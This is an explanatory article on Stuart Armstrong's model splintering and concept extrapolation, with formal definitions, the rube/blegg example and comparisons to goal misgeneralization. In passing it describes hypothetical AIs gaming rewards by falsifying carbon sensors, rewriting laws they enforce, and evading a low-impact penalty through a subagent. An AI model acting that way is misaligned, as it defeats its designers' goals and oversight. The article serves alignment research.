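# Model splintering and concept extrapolation

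## What model splintering and concept extrapolation are

Model splintering is what happens to a goal when the properties that used to define it no longer occur together under new conditions. Concept extrapolation, the proposed remedy, is safely extending the goal, or the concept behind it, to those conditions. Both terms come from Stuart Armstrong and belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. The OECD's contributor profile *Stuart Armstrong* describes him as a mathematician and philosopher who originated the "value extrapolation" approach to alignment.

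For example, suppose someone trains an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on photographs of faces. Every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it, and every other face has the word SAD. The program learns to sort these photographs without error. Then someone gives it a photograph of a smiling face with the word SAD written across it.

The training photographs don't show which group this one belongs to. It belongs with the happy ones if the trainer wanted a program that recognises emotions, but with the sad ones if the trainer wanted a program that reads text off images. Aligned AI, a company set up to develop Armstrong's idea, built a public collection of images on this pattern. In *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the company suggests that an ordinary neural network might well go by the lettering, since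 it stands out more than the expression. A system meant to recognise emotions would then fail completely, and the failure would be dangerous if the system were later given the job of making people happy, because it could do that job by writing HAPPY on things. A program that always went by the expression would be no better, since the trainer may have wanted it to read the text. Aligned AI wants a program that works out both possible classifiers and then asks a person which to use.

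### The basic terms

A feature is a property that a model uses to describe the world, such as colour, pressure or a facial expression. A world model is an agent's representation of which features exist and how they go together. In the training photographs, expression and text always go together, so a model can fit those photographs without distinguishing the two.

Labelled data are examples that come with the right answer attached, as the first photographs did, and unlabelled data are examples without it. Unlabelled photographs with mismatched faces and words would show the program that the two can differ, and so that there is a reason to ask which one its trainer cared about, but they would not contain the answer. The training distribution is the range of cases, common and rare, from which the training examples come. The mismatched photograph lies outside it.

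People also have something like a training distribution, which Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes as the real and imagined situations over which people have at least vague preferences. His example is an AI chief executive that learns to maximise a company's stock value from examples of good and bad decisions. Even if its designers have ruled out crude failures, such as hacking the stock ticker, it may still try something so odd that no human has a settled view of whether it is good.

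A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better outcomes, and the agent tries to get the highest total it can. Designers can rarely write down what they want in that form, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually tracks what they want. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes a hypothetical AI tasked with reducing carbon emissions, whose reward depends on carbon dioxide readings from a network of sensors. The readings match the atmosphere as long as nobody tampers with the sensors, but an AI that learns to falsify the readings can get its full reward without reducing emissions.

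According to the primer, concepts can splinter because every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features, with nothing more fundamental underneath. Franklin and colleagues offer little argument for this sweeping claim, but the case for worrying about splintering only needs it to hold for the concepts people would put into a goal, and there it looks plausible. For example, they write that before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. That worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain all occurred together, and the heart was the easiest to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The usual definition is now brain death, and it would have to change again if doctors learned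 to reconstruct brains.

Happiness is a messier concept, which Armstrong's 2021 post *Reward splintering for AI design* treats as a bundle of features that includes a sense of well-being, smiling, certain brain chemicals and a tendency to tick "I am happy" in surveys. The bundle also includes features so obvious that nobody lists them, such as being a living being with a continuous identity. Someone with frozen face muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. Someone with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, is a judgement call, and so is a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever. Armstrong is inclined to count the amnesiac as happy and to classify the program as something else.

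The exact boundary of "happiness" would matter little if we used the word only to describe people, but it matters when an AI has the task of increasing happiness. A definition of "true happiness" that excludes people with amnesia removes their happiness from the AI's target, so the AI may freely sacrifice it to other goals.

### From one imperfect model to another

Armstrong described the general problem in 2020, when he was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Someone has a good idea for making an AI safe but has to express it in a model of the world, and all such models are imperfect. Later the designers or the AI switch to a different imperfect model. The idea is then either undermined, meaning it no longer ensures what it used to, or underdefined, meaning it could be interpreted in several ways.

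The move can happen in more than one way. Heart surgery changed the world itself. In other cases the world stays the same and the agent learns more about it. Armstrong usually takes his examples of this from physics. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from September 2022, he mentions energy and inertial mass, which made sense in a Newtonian universe but had to be redefined once it turned out that everyone measures the same speed of light however they are moving. The agent's own growing power can also cause the move. Armstrong's 2021 post describes an AI whose job is to enforce the law. During training, the AI has no influence over the law. Once it is powerful enough to affect what the law says, "enforce the law" splits into two parts, the content of the law and the degree to which people obey it, and the AI could increase obedience by rewriting the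 law. Armstrong would want an AI to be extra cautious about this last kind of change.

Some of these moves are trivial. Armstrong told AXRP that they lie on a continuum, from asking whether a repainted car is still a car to a wholesale change in what the world contains. Not every concept splits into competing versions, either. Energy had more or less one extrapolation, but the old idea of temperature in "it feels hot today" split into the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the felt warmth that a neuroscientist might study. Armstrong adds that examples from physics may mislead, because extrapolations in physics tend to be unique and clear, and those of other concepts often aren't.

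The proposal is distinctive because it studies the step from one imperfect model to another. Much theoretical work on AI instead starts from an ideal and examines how closely a real system approximates it. The best-known ideal is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and shifts its confidence among them as new observations come in. No real computer could run it. Armstrong complains that researchers study how the ideal updates and how far a practical system falls short of it, but hardly study how a practical system's current model relates to its earlier one.

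His best illustration is AIXI itself. Suppose its observations have all fit classical physics, and then it encounters quantum ones. It still predicts well, because it shifts its confidence from programs that mimic a classical world to programs that mimic a quantum one. But AIXI shifts confidence between programs after every observation, and nothing in its algorithm marks this shift as special. A designer who had stated a goal in terms of classical particles would get no signal that those terms no longer fit its observations.

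A defender of the ideal can reply that, given a rich enough set of possible worlds from the start, the change can always be described as ordinary Bayesian updating, or adjusting probabilities in light of evidence. Armstrong grants this but thinks it misleading, because the description is only available in retrospect. The hard part was that the old model lacked a feature and somebody had to decide how the goal should apply to it. Knowing that the update would have been routine with that feature doesn't help an agent that lacks it.

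His other reasons are more practical. There is no ideal morality to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover one and anti-realists hope to construct one, but neither camp yet has anything a programmer could implement, or even a procedure for finding it. People do have a partial list of moral rules of thumb and some sense of what counts as improving or extending them. Thought experiments in philosophy work on this material by separating considerations that normally occur together.

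A system also doesn't need an answer for every possible universe. If an industrial robot sorts two kinds of object and people remove the odd specimens beforehand, the robot doesn't need a full theory of either kind, but it does need a way to handle any odd specimens they miss. Even a designer who tries to cover "all of reality" will probably leave out possibilities such as time travel. A method for handling transitions between models might still work if one of those possibilities turned out to be real.

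The reason most relevant to what an AI should do is that, in Armstrong's view, attention to the point of transition helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty that look alike. If people have a clear preference but have not expressed it in enough detail, the AI should ask them. If their preferences are unsettled, more questions will not resolve the matter, and the AI needs another way to proceed. Armstrong also thinks these transition points are natural places for a system to become cautious or request feedback.

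These arguments are good reasons to work on transitions, but weaker reasons to do without an ideal altogether. A long series of individually reasonable steps can end far from where it began, and without an ideal there is no obvious standard for measuring that distance. Armstrong's answer is partly to aim for less. He suggests that a few rounds of "extend this moral model in a reasonable way" might be enough for the situations an AI will actually meet, or at least enough that nobody has to solve the whole problem in advance.

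### The names

Older and newer texts use different words for the same things. The term "model splintering" dates from 2020. By 2021 Armstrong was also writing of "reward splintering", for cases where the features that break down are ones the agent's reward depends on. In March 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman, a co-author of the primer, sorted the terms into two problems and two remedies. Model splintering is the general problem in which features or concepts that were valid in one world model break down in the move to another. Value splintering occurs when a value, reward or goal becomes invalid because it depends on those concepts. Concept extrapolation extends a concept from the old world model to the new one, and value extrapolation does this for a concept that is a value, preference, reward function or similar. "Concept extrapolation" became the usual name for the whole programme.

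The primer describes the remedy both as extending a concept *safely* to a more general context and as extending it in a way that preserves as much of its meaning as possible. These usually lead to the same result, but they can differ. For example, the safest approach for an AI tasked with preventing deaths might be to guard against both stopped hearts and dead brains, even if "death" now means only one of them.

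### How much the idea is supposed to cover

Armstrong told AXRP that he sees concept extrapolation as "the very center" of AI alignment, because alignment aims at a safe and flourishing world and nobody has rigorously defined "safe" or "flourishing" across the futures an AI might bring about. *"Generalised" models*, an undated set of his slides, lists ten familiar problems in AI safety and describes nearly all of them, in one line each, as splintering. The last is "the whole friendly AI problem", with the comment that "friendly" is well defined in typical situations.

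One entry on that list, low impact, is worth following in detail. Some researchers have tried to make AI systems safe by limiting their side effects or the power they gain, whatever their goals happen to be. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, attainable utility preservation. Take a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other goals that the agent might have had. For each of them, work out how well the agent could do at that goal if it took the action under consideration, and how well if it did nothing instead. The penalty for the action is the sum of the differences:

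$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{R'\in\mathcal{R}}\left|Q_{R'}(s,a)-Q_{R'}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. $Q_{R'}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect under goal $R'$ if it took action $a$ and from then on pursued $R'$ as well as it could. An action gets a high penalty if it would greatly increase the agent's ability to achieve many different goals, as seizing a great deal of money would, or greatly reduce it.

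In typical situations the formula matches what people mean by power, and an agent that keeps its penalty low stays modest. Armstrong constructed an exception in which the agent builds a subagent, a second machine that acts on its behalf. The formula measures only what the original agent could achieve, so it may not count the subagent's power. One can say that the concept of power has splintered, or that the concept is unchanged and only its correlation with the formula has broken. Armstrong regards the two descriptions as equivalent.

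He also says he had some difficulty finding the counterexample, which could count in the measure's favour. But an AI trying to achieve as much as possible under such a penalty is in effect searching for gaps of this kind, and a capable one may search better than Armstrong did. He proposes an AI that extends the concept of power to the new situation instead of relying on the formula. If anyone could build that, low impact would work in general, and so, he argues, would many other safety methods whose definitions hold only in ordinary conditions. The diagnosis alone isn't enough to build such an AI, though.

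In 2020 Armstrong wrote that he could connect almost every recent post he had read on AI safety to splintering. He warned that this was not necessarily a good sign, because "cure-alls cure nothing". The worry is fair, since under a loose enough definition nearly any failure of a machine in unfamiliar circumstances would count as splintering, and the term would be useless as an explanation. He still thought the idea worth pursuing, because he believed he had a framework that could solve the problem in many cases, and he set about stating it mathematically.

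## A formal definition of splintering

To describe the step from one imperfect model to another, Armstrong first needed a format that would fit both. This is hard because models differ so much in what they predict. AIXI predicts its next observation. The ideal gas law gives the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume and amount, without reference to time. General relativity constrains the shape of space-time. In Armstrong's view, knowing some facts narrows down others in all of these models, and he based his 2020 formalism on that.

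### Models and refinements

He writes a model as three things:

$$M=\{F,E,Q\}$$

$F$ is the set of features. Each feature has a name and a set of values it could take, such as the positive numbers for a temperature. It may take several values at once, like the frequency of white light, or none, like its height. $E$ is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values to which the model applies. For Newtonian mechanics, $E$ would exclude extreme speeds and gravitational fields. $Q$ is a probability distribution, and $Q(A\mid B)$ is the probability that the environment is in $A$, given that it is in $B$. Armstrong allows $Q$ to be partial, so some of these probabilities can be missing. For example, one can use the ideal gas law to work out the temperature from the pressure, volume and amount of gas, but not the pressure from the volume alone.

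The names of the features have no meaning in the mathematics, where "temperature" and "frequency of this light" are both just positive numbers. A feature's connection to something real comes mostly from $Q$. For example, if four features obey the ideal gas law, there are few things they could stand for.

A second model, $M^*=\{F^*,E^*,Q^*\}$, is a refinement of $M$ if it covers everything that $M$ covered and is at least as good there. For the first requirement, there has to be a map $q$ from some part of $E^*$, written $E^*_0$, onto $E$. "Onto" means that every old environment has at least one new environment corresponding to it, and it may have many. For the second, one uses $q$ to put the old questions to the new model:

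$$Q^*_0(A\mid B)=Q^*\big(q^{-1}(A)\mid q^{-1}(B)\big)$$

Here $q^{-1}(A)$ is the set of all new environments that $q$ sends into $A$. If the resulting probabilities are at least as good as those in $Q$, then $M^*$ is a refinement. "Good" means some mix of accuracy and simplicity, which Armstrong does not specify.

The gas laws are an example in which nothing goes wrong. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation adds a feature that varies from gas to gas, the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure, which used to be one environment, is now several, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. The map $q$ ignores the added feature and sends them all back to "a litre of gas". Averaged over the different gases, the new predictions are at least as accurate as the old ones.

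A refinement can keep the same features. If a physicist relates refraction to the sine of an angle instead of the angle itself, the new model has the same features and environments but a better $Q$. Extending Newtonian mechanics from Earth to the whole solar system keeps the features and adds environments, as does moving an AI from its training environment to a more varied one.

### Refactoring a reward

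Suppose an AI using the ideal gas law gets a reward for keeping a room at 20 degrees. When it switches to the van der Waals equation, its reward needs to make sense in the new model too. A refactoring of the old reward $R$ is any reward $R^*$ on the new model that agrees with it wherever the old model applied:

$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))\quad\text{for every } e^*\text{ in }E^*_0$$

Temperature is still a feature, so the obvious refactoring rewards 20 degrees whichever gas is in the room. But the equation constrains $R^*$ only on $E^*_0$, so $R^*$ can take any values on the rest of $E^*$.

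Armstrong shows why this matters with an example he borrows from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow in the dark. In the training environment, every object is a typical rube or a typical blegg.

The starting model has two features, red and smooth, and its $Q$ amounts to the rule that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. The reward, $R_{\text{red}}$, is the number of red objects. The refined model adds two more features, cube and dark (short for "doesn't glow in the dark"). Counting red objects is still a refactoring of the old reward. But counting smooth objects is one as well, and so is any mixture of the form

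$$R^*=a\,R_{\text{red}}+b\,R_{\text{smooth}}+c\,R_{\text{cube}}+d\,R_{\text{dark}},\qquad a+b+c+d=1$$

To see why, take a batch with $n$ rubes and any number of bleggs. There are $n$ red objects, $n$ smooth ones, $n$ cubes and $n$ dark ones, so the total is $(a+b+c+d)\,n = n$. So every mixture gives the right answer on every batch the AI could have seen in training.

Now a red, furred, dark cube comes down the line. It has every feature of a rube except smoothness, so it scores $a+c+d$, or $1-b$. The training data don't constrain $b$ on its own, and the weights don't have to lie between 0 and 1, so the object's value could be any number. One mixture Armstrong considers has weights of 1 for cube, 0.5 each for smooth and dark, and −1 for red, even though the human was using redness to label the objects.

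| Reward | Rube | Blegg | Red, furred, dark cube | Blue, smooth, dark cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four features equally | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the last of these rewards, an AI that could make its own objects would prefer a blue, smooth, dark cube to a real rube.

The same reward has the wrong sign on redness, but this does no harm until the features stop being correlated. Suppose the AI sees an object poorly and can tell only that it is red. Its $Q$ still connects red with smooth, cube and dark, so the AI infers those three features and counts the object as a rube.

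Two agents can also face the same ambiguity without sharing any features. One might classify objects by colour and texture and the other by shape and glow, yet they agree on every training object. If both refine their models to include all four features, they arrive at the same set of refactorings, because a refactoring depends only on the values the old reward took, whichever feature produced them. An AI could therefore discover that a person's goal has become ambiguous without knowing which feature the person had in mind.

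### When a refinement splinters a reward

In the technical version of the definition, from August 2020, Armstrong considers only natural refactorings, those that satisfy "some naturalness or simplicity properties". A refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no unique natural refactoring on the new model. A reward can therefore have several refactorings without being splintered, as long as exactly one of them is natural. When a reward is splintered, there are usually several natural refactorings that disagree, as counting red objects and counting smooth objects do once there are furred rubes. The definition also covers the case where there are none, because every way of extending the old reward is too contrived.

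Extra features don't splinter a reward by themselves. Once the AI learns about shape, it can represent a blue cube, but as long as its $Q$ gives blue cubes a probability of zero, all the mixtures agree about everything it expects to meet. Armstrong also tries splitting colour into four shades: red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue. If every rube is one of the first two and every blegg one of the last two, the reward again carries over. It splinters only when features that used to go together diverge in environments with a nonzero probability.

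*Reward splintering for AI design* gives an example in which a person clicks a button after each interaction with an AI to say whether they are happy or disappointed with it, and the clicks determine the reward. Later the AI develops a feature for whether the person smiled and finds that, in its training data, smiles and clicks match almost perfectly. The reward could depend on either, but so far this makes no practical difference. The reward splinters when the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random.

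Learning more can also undo splintering. The same post describes an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. It gets rewards for enforcing the law and for making people happy, and the two never conflict in training. When they do conflict, the AI cannot tell what the total reward should be. But it might then find a feature, such as its programmers' approval, that accounts for both kinds of reward in the training data and is still defined when they conflict.

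Armstrong extends the definition from rewards to features by defining, for any feature and range of its values, a reward that is 1 when the feature is in that range and 0 when it isn't. A refinement splinters the feature if it splinters any such reward, and it splinters the model if it splinters at least one feature. His example is total rest mass, which splinters in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a system is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity the two differ, because the parts' energy of motion also contributes to the mass of the system, so "total rest mass" could mean either.

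Calling a whole model splintered because one of its features has splintered sets a low standard, which most big changes in science would meet. For an AI's goal, a splintered feature matters only if the goal depends on it. For example, an AI rewarded for counting rubes has no reason to stop and ask questions when its model of physics becomes relativistic.

### Why the AI should go back to the training model

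If $R_1$ is a refactoring of $R_0$, and $R_2$ is a refactoring of $R_1$, then $R_2$ is also a refactoring of $R_0$. The same isn't always true of natural refactorings, and Armstrong draws a practical lesson from that.

Suppose that in training all the red objects are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs, whereas in the wider world colour and shape are independent. An AI that represents only colour learns to count red objects. It then makes two moves:

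1. It enters the wider world, still representing only colour. The one natural refactoring is to go on counting red objects.
2. It learns to represent shape. It has been counting red objects in a world where some of them are eggs, so the natural refactoring is again to count red objects.

Neither move looks ambiguous on its own, but the reward splinters if the AI goes straight from the colour-only model of its training to the final model, which includes both features and the wider world. With shape now visible in the training data, the labels fit "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" equally well. When the AI went step by step, it settled on colour only because it happened to learn about shape late.

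Armstrong concludes that an AI whose reward comes from a training environment should look for splintering by comparing each new model with a model of that environment, rather than with the latest version of its reward. The AI can then catch ambiguities in features that nobody noticed during training. For example, it might learn only later that objects have contents, and that many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. If it then checked the training environment, it would find that every rube there contained palladium, so the old labels don't determine whether a vanadium rube counts.

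This only works if the AI can still look up the new feature in its old data. If the factory kept only photographs, the AI could check shape but not contents. Following the advice therefore means keeping richer records of training than the original task seemed to need.

### How much depends on "natural"

Without the restriction to natural refactorings, the definition would be useless, as Armstrong shows with a single object. Imagine an environment with about a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, and add one more rube, an ordinary one in every respect. One refactoring counts all the red objects. Another counts all the red objects except the new one. Both match the training data, which didn't include the new rube, and they disagree about it. So an exact copy of something in the training set would splinter the reward. Keeping the training set as it was for a few more seconds would do it too,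 since a reward might count red objects only until the moment training ended. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman built his predicate "grue" on the same trick.)

Armstrong's fuller definition deals with this by requiring that a natural refactoring be simple to define. It also relaxes the earlier equation, so that the new reward only has to approximately equal the old one where the old model applied. Splintering then means that two natural refactorings are not approximately equal. Armstrong admits that this leaves the definition full of "caveats and weaselly terms", but replies that one can make them more precise. "Simple" could mean algorithmic simplicity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the reward. A numerical measure of error could replace "approximately equal", and splintering would then come in degrees.

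This solves the problem of the extra rube, since a program that counts every red object except one is longer than a program that counts them all. But someone still has to decide how much disagreement is too much. If there is one furred rube among a billion ordinary ones, counting red objects and counting smooth objects give totals that differ by one. A sorting robot can ignore that difference, but an AI with its own factory can't, because it could make millions of furred rubes.

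The 2021 post on reward splintering has a measure that handles this better. Each candidate reward gets a score for fit, which is higher the simpler it is and the more closely it matches the labels. The measure is the gap between two figures. The first is the average, weighted by fit, of the most the AI could achieve on each candidate by pursuing it alone. The second is the most that any single policy could achieve on the weighted average of the candidates. Suppose two equally weighted candidates could each reach 100 on their own. If one policy gets 100 on both, the gap is zero, and it doesn't matter which reward is right. If the best compromise averages 60, the gap is 40. The reward has splintered significantly once the gap passes some threshold, which somebody still has to choose. The measure depends on what the AI could bring about, so a rare object counts for a lot if the AI can mass-produce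 it.

The simplicity of a reward is harder to define. Armstrong points out that it makes a big difference whether a model's new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperature". "Keep the divergence at zero" is a very simple goal, but the same goal is longer if the only available feature is temperature, because it has to include the standard value. Measures of program length have the same weakness, since they depend on the programming language. In the 2021 version, the AI also creates and updates its own features, apart from the reward, so which refactorings count as natural depends partly on features that no human chose.

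The natural refactoring can also be the wrong one. A commenter on the formalism imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, but a preference for simplicity rules out exceptions like "sort every rube except that one". If the robot has a feature for "in the display case", the exception is easy to state and a person could explain it. Without such a feature, the robot has no sign that anything is ambiguous.

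The definition can't be applied until someone supplies the features, a measure of simplicity and a tolerance for disagreement. It is most convincing when the competing rewards are about equally simple on any sensible measure, like "count the red ones" and "count the smooth ones". Many of the cases that worry Armstrong are of that type. When one reward is somewhat more complicated than another, the result depends on choices that he leaves open.

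### Generalised models

In early 2021 Armstrong recast the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them, called morphisms. The central requirement is that morphisms compose: doing one and then another must give a third morphism. *Generalised models as a category* takes models as the objects. For a morphism between models $M_0$ and $M_1$ it uses a relation $r$, which links environments in one model to environments in the other. Writing $r(A)$ for everything linked to the set $A$, the relation has to satisfy two conditions for all sets of environments $A$ in $M_0$ and $B$ in $M_1$:

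$$Q_0(A)\le Q_1(r(A)),\qquad Q_1(B)\le Q_0(r^{-1}(B))$$

Armstrong thinks of probability as flowing along the links. Suppose one model gives "a litre of gas" a probability of 0.3, and the other splits this into nitrogen at 0.2 and oxygen at 0.1. All 0.3 can flow to nitrogen and oxygen, and both conditions hold. If the second model gave nitrogen and oxygen only 0.1 each, the first condition would fail.

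A relation is more general than the earlier version's map $q$, which always runs from a finer model to a coarser one. A relation can link many environments to many others, so it can also connect two models when neither refines the other. Armstrong writes that its special cases include coarse-graining, refinement and the addition or removal of environments, and suggests that most model changes are a refinement followed by an improvement in $Q$. To show how widely the format applies, he also explains how to rewrite Cartesian frames as generalised models. Cartesian frames are from a separate formalism in which an agent's choice and the state of its surroundings together determine the resulting world.

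When the two conditions hold, one can construct a larger model that has the features of both models. Armstrong takes this to mean that the two are consistent facets of one underlying reality. But the conditions are too strict for ordinary learning. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.4 and the AI then learns that it's dry, the updated model has no rainy environments to match that 0.4. He therefore allowed imperfect morphisms, where the probabilities don't quite match. One measure of the mismatch is how much probability would have to move in one of the models to make the relation fit. He also dropped $E$ from the definition and set $Q$ to zero outside $E$. This makes the definition simpler, but it treats situations the model doesn't cover in the same way as situations it rules out.

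Armstrong's slides give a mixed assessment of how much this helps with splintering. Changes of environment fit the category well, but improvements to $Q$ don't, and neither do features, because the basic morphisms don't use them. The poor fit with features matters a good deal, since whether a refactoring is natural depends on which features are available to state it in. Natural refactorings couldn't serve as the morphisms themselves, because morphisms must compose and natural refactorings sometimes don't.

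*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, written by a category theorist in May 2022, concludes that nobody has yet found the right class of morphisms. One problem is that a relation only specifies whether two environments are compatible, whereas the models are probabilistic, so many different distributions can fit the same relation. The paper suggests making the morphism a probability distribution over the features of both models. One could then recover each model by averaging out the other's features, though this may not always be possible when $Q$ is partial. According to the paper, a successful version would allow proofs that a given way of updating a model is safe or that it must sometimes fail, but someone must first settle what the morphisms are.

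According to the same critique, Armstrong used the category version only as "a convenient mental tool" and remained unconvinced that category theory was a valuable approach to splintering. This doubt doesn't affect the 2020 definition, which doesn't depend on category theory. Armstrong did say that the exercise had taught him how general relations could connect different models. But when a reader offered to develop the category further, he answered that he would first work on practical questions of splintering, then see whether the formalism was useful for them.

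## How splintering differs from distribution shift, goal misgeneralization and ontological crisis

Splintering is easily confused with three other problems that can arise when an AI system leaves familiar conditions. Distribution shift is a property of data, while goal misgeneralization is a property of a trained policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. An ontological crisis happens to an agent whose goal refers to things that its new model of the world doesn't contain. Splintering is a relation between a concept and a change of model, so whether "rube" has splintered depends on both the old model and the new one.

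### Distribution shift

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines a distribution shift as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test environments. The definition doesn't refer to a goal or a learner, so one could establish a shift by comparing two sources of photographs before training anything on either.

Many distribution shifts are harmless. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The temperatures in its training reports average 10°C, with a standard deviation of 5°C. Reports from hotter countries might average 20°C, with a standard deviation of 4°C, but "temperature" would still mean the same thing.

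Now suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". This is also a shift, because the reading no longer tracks the wind. Friedl and colleagues suppose that somebody checks the answers against a different station, so the right answer is the actual wind. If the trainers had only checked answers against the same report the AI was reading, their feedback would have fitted "give the wind" and "give the reading" equally well, and the jammed gauge would have splintered the goal.

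### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use "goal misgeneralization" to describe an agent that stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In their best-known example, the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers move the coin, the agent generally ignores it and runs to the end. They call the reward the agent trained on, $R$, its intended objective, and the different reward it appears to maximise, $R'$, its behavioural objective.

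Armstrong and colleagues put this in two lines:

$$\text{In training }(\mathcal{E}):\quad \pi\approx\pi_{R'}\approx\pi_{R}$$

$$\text{In the test }(\mathcal{E}'):\quad \pi\approx\pi_{R'}\not\approx\pi_{R}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ is the set of test environments. $\pi_{R}$ is a policy that maximises $R$ in the environments given on that line, and $\pi_{R'}$ does the same for $R'$. In training, the two policies behave alike, and the agent behaves like both. In the test environments they behave differently, and the agent behaves like $\pi_{R'}$.

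Langosco and colleagues give a different formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. It compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour: that the agent is maximising some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. A policy misgeneralises if it gets little reward in the test environment and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the reward-maximising explanation. This excludes agents that simply stop behaving coherently.

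Both versions belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition intended for any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of further training, gets it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it can be viewed as doing that task well without that tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

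One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask the user for the values of exactly two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. Gopher can do the sum, but it had picked up the goal of asking at least one question.

An agent can misgeneralise even when its reward hasn't splintered. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In longer episodes the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though it had never been rewarded for picking up a shield. The training rewards were enough to rule out "collect shields" as the goal,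 but the agent learned something close to it because pursuing that goal worked well enough in training. A method that looked only for rival rewards that fit the training data would not flag this case.

The two ideas also treat the intended goal differently. The second line of the definition compares the agent with a policy that maximises $R$ in the test environments, so $R$ must already have values there. It does in the coin example, but people may not have settled what $R$ is for a concept like happiness when it is applied to someone who can't form new memories. The agent then has no correct behaviour to depart from, but the case still counts as splintering.

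### Definitions since 2025

Some recent writers use "goal misgeneralization" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, which could cover failures where the model isn't pursuing any goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, keep the reference to a goal but suggest that reward tampering, where an agent interferes with its own reward, can count as goal misgeneralization. They contrast goal misgeneralization with goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what the designers want.

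Technical work now separates the situation that makes the failure possible from the agent that fails more carefully than it used to. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A maze layout distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount $C$. A "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" is a move from training, where a share $\alpha$ of the layouts distinguishes the goals, to deployment, where a larger share $\beta$ does. Neither definition depends on what a particular mouse has learned.

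Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training finds some policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, that policy may be one that always heads for the corner. They propose training the mouse to do well on whichever layouts leave it furthest below the best possible score. In theory, this keeps the shortfall in deployment to at most $\varepsilon$, but the proof assumes that the mouse can train in distinguishing layouts and get reliable rewards there. They leave for future work the case where the true goal is underspecified in those layouts, which is the case that interests Armstrong.

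In this newer work, the closest concept to a splintered reward is what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. They define goal misgeneralization separately. An agent misgeneralizes if it is fully competent at the intended goal in training but, on new distributions, is fully competent at another goal and very bad at the intended one. Training may produce such an agent if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it outside the training distributions, and the training method doesn't favor some competent agents over others.

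This ambiguity differs slightly from having several refactorings, because Friedl and colleagues compare the best policies for each goal, whereas a refactoring has to match the old reward's values. A reward of two points per rube has the same optimal policies as a reward of one point per rube, but isn't a refactoring of it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model and the true environment have the same variables, deliberately setting aside cases where an agent's concepts differ from its designers'. Their framework therefore covers the coin example but not an agent that discovers new physics.

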